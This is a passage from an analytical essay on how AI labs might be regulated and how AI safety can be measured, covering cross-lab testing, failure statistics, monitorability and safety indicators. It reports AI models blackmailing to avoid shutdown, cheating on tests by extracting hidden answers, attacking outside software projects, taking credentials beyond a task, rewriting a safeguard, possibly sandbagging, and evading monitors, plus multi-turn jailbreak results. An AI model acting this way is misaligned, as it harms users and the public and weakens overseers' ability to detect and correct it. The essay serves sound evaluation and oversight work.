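|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Lab must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
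| Lab must reach 0.5 and specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last rule doubles safety and leaves both companies better off than no rule. A promise wouldn't achieve this, because if the lab voluntarily invested 0.5, the specialist would still prefer to add only 0.25. Regulation helps because each company knows that the other can't back out. Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak floor on the specialist can backfire in every game of this type where both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation, provided the two investments don't interfere with each other too much. In their model, a rule that binds only the lab never backfires, although it may cost the lab money.

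This is an argument against regulating only the uses of AI and not its developers. But the model leaves out much of what labs and governments are disputing. It has only one lab, so there is no race, and it treats safety as a quantity that a specialist can add to. A hospital's software supplier can add checks on medical advice, but it can't do anything about an AI system that escapes during training. A rule that covers only specialists would be useless against that danger, even if the lab didn't respond by doing less safety work itself.

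SB 53 puts its duties on the developer, which is safer in this model. But it mostly requires labs to publish and follow their own plans, so a lab can set itself a low standard. The accord also covers developers but has no penalties. Neither is equivalent to the rules in the last two rows of the table.

### Do large labs want rules that hurt their rivals?

Critics often suspect large labs of asking for regulation to protect themselves. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion piece in Hot Air, argues that Amodei's proposals would put rivals under the supervision of evaluators with financial and personal links to Anthropic. The article appeared shortly after Anthropic went public, when it had even more to gain from keeping competitors behind.

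The general worry is reasonable. Complying with a law may cost about the same for companies of very different sizes. For example, a hypothetical cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. A limit on the pace of development could also preserve the current ranking of companies, because a company six months behind would have fewer chances to catch up. Amodei has an obvious interest in both effects, whatever his motives.

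Some details of his proposals don't fit the charge well. The proposals would apply only to frontier companies, not smaller ones, Diario TI reports. They would also let states impose stricter rules on Anthropic and keep it liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if it had complied with the new law. A company that wanted only protection would probably ask for a single federal standard and immunity for those who met it. Anthropic could still be acting out of self-interest, since it may expect to meet strict rules more easily than its rivals. Hot Air's claim that Anthropic and its circle control the evaluators also goes further than the known facts. METR takes no money from the leading labs, though personal ties and dependence on access are real concerns.

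Even a purely selfish company can give an accurate warning. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but the danger is real. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that both Baptists and bootleggers supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits were no evidence about whether the Baptists were right. Likewise, Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, but Huang's interest in selling them doesn't make his scepticism false.

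A speaker's interests matter when other people have to take the speaker's word. Only Anthropic can see how quickly its internal models are improving, so its own figures deserve some suspicion, and METR's estimate from internal data and interviews is more useful. For the attack on Hugging Face, readers can rely on METR's investigation without trusting either lab's chief executive. A proposer's motives are a better reason to check a rule's text for hidden advantages, for example in who licenses the auditors, than to dismiss the danger the rule addresses.

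### Two rivals test each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic checked some of each other's claims directly by running their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published the results in August.

Each company found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most of its alignment tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. In artificial scenarios, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the correct instructions when a user's request conflicted with the developer's,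 but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests. It also noticed that its automated grader had made mistakes.

Testing can reveal differences in priorities. In one test that used questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined much less often but made more errors. Which approach is safer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so the companies could agree on all the results and still want different behaviour from their models.

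The companies carried out the exercise even though they were fierce competitors. That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a commercial dispute, but said it would keep allowing access for safety testing. A lab today could likewise let a rival test its model but bar it from using the results to build a competing product.

Each lab chose its own tests and knew its own models better, which could have skewed the comparison either way. The exercise also covered only models already released, and neither company could delay the other's next release. OpenAI's complaint in November 2026 was about standards for much more capable models that rivals are still training. To have such a model checked, Anthropic would have to give a competitor, or an evaluator acting for both, access to it before release, when it is most valuable to copy.

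## Measuring safety when failures are rare or hidden

Even if labs tested each other's models every year, it would be hard to find out whether this made anyone safer. Serious failures are rare, labs can hide them, and people argue most about the models that are most likely to fail. This makes it unreliable to compare the number of serious failures before and after a change, or between labs that argue a lot and those that don't.

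### How little a clean record proves

A lab has released 20 models without a serious failure. If each release fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean releases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 releases, the bound is 13.9%, so the lab's record is compatible with a failure rate of almost one in seven. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives 15% for 20 releases, which is slightly too high, but it is more accurate for longer records. A lab would need about 300 clean releases to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

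The formula also treats all releases as alike. A lab's twentieth model may be able to break into servers that its first couldn't, so the early successes are weaker evidence about the next release than the formula implies.

Comparing two ways of working takes even more releases. Suppose a new review process cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of releases they need in each group is approximately:

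n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With failure rates of 2% and 1%, the study would need 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 releases with the new process and as many without it. If ten labs each released ten models a year, the study would take 46 years. With only 100 releases in each group, the better process would have at least as many failures as the worse one about 39% of the time.

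### When helpful dissent looks harmful

More data wouldn't help if people object mainly to risky releases. In an invented example, a lab makes 100 risky releases and 900 ordinary ones. Dissent halves the failure rate in both groups, from 20% to 10% for risky releases and from 1% to 0.5% for ordinary ones. Someone dissents in 80% of the risky cases and only 10% of the ordinary ones. Releases that drew dissent would then fail about 5% of the time and the rest about 1.5%, even though dissent reduced failures in both groups.

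| Releases | Number | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, with dissent | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Risky, without dissent | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Ordinary, with dissent | 90 | 0.45 | 0.5% |
| Ordinary, without dissent | 810 | 8.1 | 1% |
| All with dissent | 170 | 8.45 | 5.0% |
| All without dissent | 830 | 12.1 | 1.5% |

Releases with dissent fail more than three times as often as the others, even though dissent prevented about eight failures. An executive who saw only the last two rows could conclude that arguments make releases worse. But people argue more about riskier models, which also fail more often. Statisticians call this confounding, and it may also affect the correlations between conflict and performance in ordinary teams.

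The usual remedy is to compare risky releases only with other risky releases, but this requires knowing which releases are risky. Suppose the lab rates each model before anyone objects, and correctly labels 80% of the risky models and 90% of the ordinary ones. Among models rated risky, those with dissent would fail 8.8% of the time and the others 4.1%. Among models rated ordinary, the figures would be 2.1% and 1.1%. Dissent would still look harmful in both groups, because reviewers had noticed dangers that the lab missed in its ratings. This bias gets worse as reviewers get better at noticing such dangers.

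A lab could avoid the problem by assigning an extra critic to randomly chosen releases, much as California randomly chose workplaces for safety inspections. The lab would have far too few releases to detect a change in serious failures, but it could compare something more common, such as the number of flaws reviewers found before launch.

### Labs that report more look worse

The public can only count the incidents that a lab notices and discloses. If an open lab has 10 incidents in a year, notices 90% of them and discloses 80% of those, the public hears about seven. If a secretive lab has 30, notices 50% of them and discloses 20% of those, the public hears about three. The secretive lab would look less than half as dangerous as the open one, although it had three times as many incidents.

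Comparing a lab with its own past can be equally misleading. If its incidents fall from 50 to 25 a year while better monitoring raises the share it detects from 20% to 60%, the number it records rises from 10 to 15. The hospital units with approachable managers recorded more medication errors for a similar reason. A board that rewards executives when recorded incidents fall may therefore give them an incentive to look less carefully.

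### Three time horizons for one model

Labs can run thousands of tests before a release, so using test scores avoids the shortage of data. But a test is only useful if people agree on what counts as passing.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

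| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Each way of counting has an argument for it. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but breaking into the test is a sign of skill. A model that cheats on a hard task might also have solved it honestly without the shortcut. If a safety framework required stricter safeguards above 40 hours, two reviewers could agree about everything Sol did and still disagree about whether those safeguards applied.

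METR nevertheless concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This inference is reasonable, but it is less independent of OpenAI than a conclusion based on METR's own measurements would have been. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

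Sol cheated openly enough for OpenAI to catch it, and OpenAI shared the incidents. This partly reassured METR, which thought the company would probably also notice more serious problems, such as a model systematically seeking power. But METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

### GPT-6 Astra's better scores

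The next flagship model, Astra, showed far fewer faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding tool. Sol and Astra each continued every task from the same point, while another model simulated the responses of the tools they used. An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at this level or above, and Sol received 73.

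If both models were equally prone to such behaviour and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks behaviour as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such flags could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks, which would be five or six a week at 100,000 tasks a week. The bound covers only behaviour that the monitor recognises, in simulated tasks.

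#### Recognising the test

A model that recognises a test can behave better in it than it would in real use. In the simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This alone can't explain why Astra received 53% fewer flags than Sol. Even if both models had behaved perfectly whenever they mentioned a test and were otherwise identical, Astra would have received only about 7% fewer. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer. However, Astra may have recognised more tests without writing it down.

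Outside testers had more trouble with models' awareness of being tested. In an Apollo Research experiment where models labelled data for AI welfare research, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo also had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

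The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise, for example by using fake identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. In OpenAI's own test of a tempting shortcut, Astra never attacked the planted target, so a score of zero on one test doesn't guarantee zero on a similar one. But Astra often suspected that the institute's exercise was a simulation, so the results may overstate how readily it would attack real projects. Good behaviour in a test it recognises may likewise overstate its restraint.

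#### Reasoning that reveals less

OpenAI also found that Astra's monitorability had fallen. To measure monitorability, OpenAI gives one model a task and asks a second model, the monitor, about what the first one did. In some tests, researchers plant a hint and the monitor must determine whether it influenced the answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps the model took or determine whether it cheated. The score is the share of cases where the behavior occurred that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

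Monitors that saw only Astra's reasoning did worse than they had with Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less of it, sometimes almost none. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions also generally did worse. Those that saw only its actions did better, but the improvement was not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra's monitor caught the leak more often than Sol's did because Astra hid the figures less skilfully.

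Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow odd instructions while reasoning, such as alternating between capital and lowercase letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with this control might also be able to leave out an incriminating sentence, though OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text.

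Lower monitorability makes the better alignment scores harder to interpret, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation partly by judging the models' reasoning. In a hypothetical case where the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Sol's 73 flags would correspond to about 91 actual cases and Astra's 34 flags to about 85. Nearly all of Astra's apparent improvement would then be due to the monitor missing more of its misbehaviour. The real difference in catch rates may be much smaller, since the monitor could also see the models' actions.

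Astra also does better on tests that depend more on actions. In one, a safety check had just blocked a command. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In another, the model ran into a barrier such as a refused login. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. OpenAI built both tests after finishing Astra's training, so Astra can't have been trained on them. Astra probably behaves better than Sol in everyday work, but the tests are much weaker evidence of how it would behave if it had a reason to hide what it was doing.

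Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like. OpenAI acknowledged that it would probably be unable to catch the model doing this covertly. An author published by Redwood Research was more broadly unsure whether current techniques alone could reliably catch a misaligned model in about a year's time.

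OpenAI released Astra because it regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. The position is coherent, but confidence in alignment depends on tests that become less informative as monitoring gets weaker. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. The system card doesn't give the limit, so outsiders won't know when OpenAI has reached it.

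### One question or a whole conversation

Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests have a simpler weakness. Many send a single message and record the answer, while a real attacker rephrases the request and tries again. Cisco researchers compared the two methods on 15 models from five companies, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single messages and 73% over a conversation. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8%.

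Labs have since replaced several of these models, so the figures are out of date as a ranking, but they still show that a buyer or regulator could pick the wrong model by trusting single-message scores. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of conversational attacks, so even an accurate score for one setting may not apply to the version people use.

Anthropic made a similar criticism of the field, including its own practice, on 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." Anthropic objected to relying on refusal rates and on tests of single messages. A model that refuses every question about suicide will get a perfect refusal score but fail everyone who needs help. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user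 who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question sounds harmless, so only a test of the whole conversation would reveal the problem.

Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and failing the tested model if it responds badly at any point. Another model usually does the grading, which introduces errors. The grader may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from its own company, or pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic therefore wants labs to check these graders against human experts and report how uncertain the results are.

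Even an imprecise test can justify caution if it shows that a small risk is still too large to ignore. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, the research organisation Epoch AI found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build a bioweapon, largely because the tests revealed so little. But it thought Anthropic had been largely justified in activating stricter safeguards, since the tests did show that the danger was plausible.

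### BP's falling injury rate

Since serious accidents are rare and test scores can mislead, labs and regulators also look for leading indicators, measures meant to warn of serious harm before it occurs. These indicators can also mislead. Worker injuries at the oil company BP's American refineries were becoming less common when its Texas City refinery exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people.

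An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker investigated BP's five American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The panel accepted that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls. But according to *BP ignored big safety issues* (Porretto, 2007), BP had taken this as a sign of good process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. A summary by the US Department of Energy (2007) concluded that the injury figures had created "a false sense of confidence".

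The injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of explosions because everyday injuries and explosions have different causes. Handrails and good boots prevent falls, but they don't stop a corroded pipe from bursting. According to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, consultants working for the panel found that BP had neglected dangerously thin pipes and let equipment tests become overdue. The number of overdue tests would have been a better indicator of explosion risk than the number of injuries, although it would have made the company look worse.

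A lab could make BP's mistake by treating a rising refusal rate in its chatbot as evidence that its agents won't escape. Refusals depend mostly on how the lab trained the chatbot to answer people, while an escape also depends on network settings, credentials and whether anyone reads the alerts.

### Near misses, repairs and overruled objections

After the Texas City refinery explosion, the CSB, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP's executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators. AI labs could use several indicators that track danger more directly than refusal rates do, but people can misread or manipulate each of them.

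Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In the simulation of Codex tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another task, it rewrote a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. Neither action harmed anyone, but both show how an agent could gain access that nobody meant to give it.

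The number of near misses a lab finds depends on how hard people look. A lab could have staff read 500 randomly chosen records of agents' work every month and report the share that contained a near miss. If five did, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Unlike a raw count, this estimate would not rise just because the lab had bought a better monitor, though it would miss anything that readers can't recognise. Collecting near misses is also useless if nobody acts on them. ISHN reported that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries.

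The average time from a warning to a fix shows whether a lab acts on warnings. It is easy to understand, and a lab has plenty of warnings to average over. But an average that counts only fixed problems leaves out those still open, which may be the worst. If a lab fixes nine small problems in two days each and leaves a dangerous one open for 200 days, the average is two days. A better report would also show how long each unresolved warning has been open, grouped by severity.

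It can also be unclear when a problem is fixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect misbehaviour. Most training then resumed, but some environments stayed paused until people could review them or an improved classifier was ready. Anthropic could honestly date the repair to the first classifier or to the last review. If a board rewards short repair times, staff will have a reason to choose the earlier date and restart training sooner.

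Labs could also record each safety objection that executives overrule, the executives' reasons, and what happened afterwards. A board could then see whether executives keep giving the same reason, for example that competitors already sell something similar. But the record is a poor way to judge who was right. If executives overrule 50 objections to models that each have a 2% chance of serious failure, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 will fail. The executives will then seem to have been right every time, even if they had agreed to accept only a 1% risk for each model.

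A high share of overruled objections can mean that executives are ignoring good objections or that staff are making weak ones. A low share can mean that staff have stopped objecting unless they expect to win. Records of objections need to include those that people withdrew, and someone outside the management chain should occasionally ask staff what they decided not to write down.

### Outside ratings

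Most outsiders can't see any of these records, so they often rely on ratings. One of the best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The July edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and graded each company in each area. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

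The index puts scattered policies in one place and makes it embarrassing for a company to have none. Its reviewers also criticised the leading companies. They marked companies down for weakening promises to pause, and recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

The Future of Life Institute's safety grades are based mostly on what companies publish and promise, and one indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In an earlier survey for the institute, OpenAI wrote that it had "the final say" over which parts of outside testers' reports appear in its system cards. A more open company can therefore earn a better grade without being less dangerous, whereas incident counts tend to make more open companies look worse.

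The reviewers could choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all seven found a company mediocre or that they disagreed sharply. The overall grade also hides important differences between areas. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety, the area closest to the catastrophes that worry its own staff, and no company scored higher there. An investor who looked only at the overall grade could miss this weakness, as a BP director who read only injury rates could miss the risk of a major accident.

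Ratings also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Astra. It also added two indicators in this edition, one on military use and one on how companies respond to harm, so changes in a company's grade may be partly due to the new criteria.

### Scoring forecasts made before the decision

A lab can learn something about the quality of its decisions without waiting for an accident. Before each release, the lab can ask everyone involved to privately write down their reasons and their probabilities for specific events. It can then compare the forecasts with what happened.

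The question has to have an answer that will become known, such as whether outside testers will find a universal jailbreak within 30 days of release. In this invented example, a safety researcher and a product manager make forecasts for ten releases.

| Releases | Jailbreak found? | Researcher's forecast | Manager's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | No | 60% | 10% |
| 7 | No | 10% | 10% |

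The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researcher's score is (2 × 0.4² + 0.6² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10, or 0.075. The manager's is (2 × 0.9² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10, or 0.17, slightly worse than the 0.16 for someone who gave the average rate of 20% every time. The researcher did much better even though one of her three warnings was a false alarm.

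Ten releases are too few to be sure that she is the better forecaster. If testers had found only one of the two jailbreaks, her score would have been 0.095 and the manager's 0.09. The lab could collect data faster by asking several questions about each release, for example whether a monitor will miss a planted attack or whether an outside evaluator will dispute the lab's risk rating. It should also choose some questions whose answers will become known even if it blocks the release. Otherwise it can't score the forecasts that led it to block one.

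In theory, the score rewards honesty, because someone who believes the probability is q but reports f makes her expected score worse by (f − q)². But this penalty is tiny for rare events. The researcher who believed that a model had a 2% chance of being unsafe would expect to worsen her score by only 0.03², or 0.0009, if she said 5%, and she would probably accept that to get the model blocked.

Rare events also make it almost impossible to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% per release, another puts it at 2%, and the second is right. Twenty releases would still have a 67% chance of passing without a catastrophe. If they did, the first reviewer would have a Brier score (mean squared error, where lower is better) of 0.000001 and the second 0.0004, so the reviewer who underestimated the danger twentyfold would score better. A catastrophe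 would reverse the ranking, but too late to help prevent that catastrophe. Skill at predicting jailbreaks also does not prove skill at predicting catastrophes, which may have different causes.

For catastrophes, the written reasons are more useful than the scores. Someone who doesn't know how a release turned out can read the reasons and judge whether the reviewers used the available evidence, considered how the model might have fooled their tests, and answered the objections. In the earlier example of two labs with the same hidden network flaw, a reader could tell which lab had decided well without knowing whose model escaped. The careful lab's file would describe weeks of attempts to break its own isolation, and the hasty lab's file would contain no such tests.
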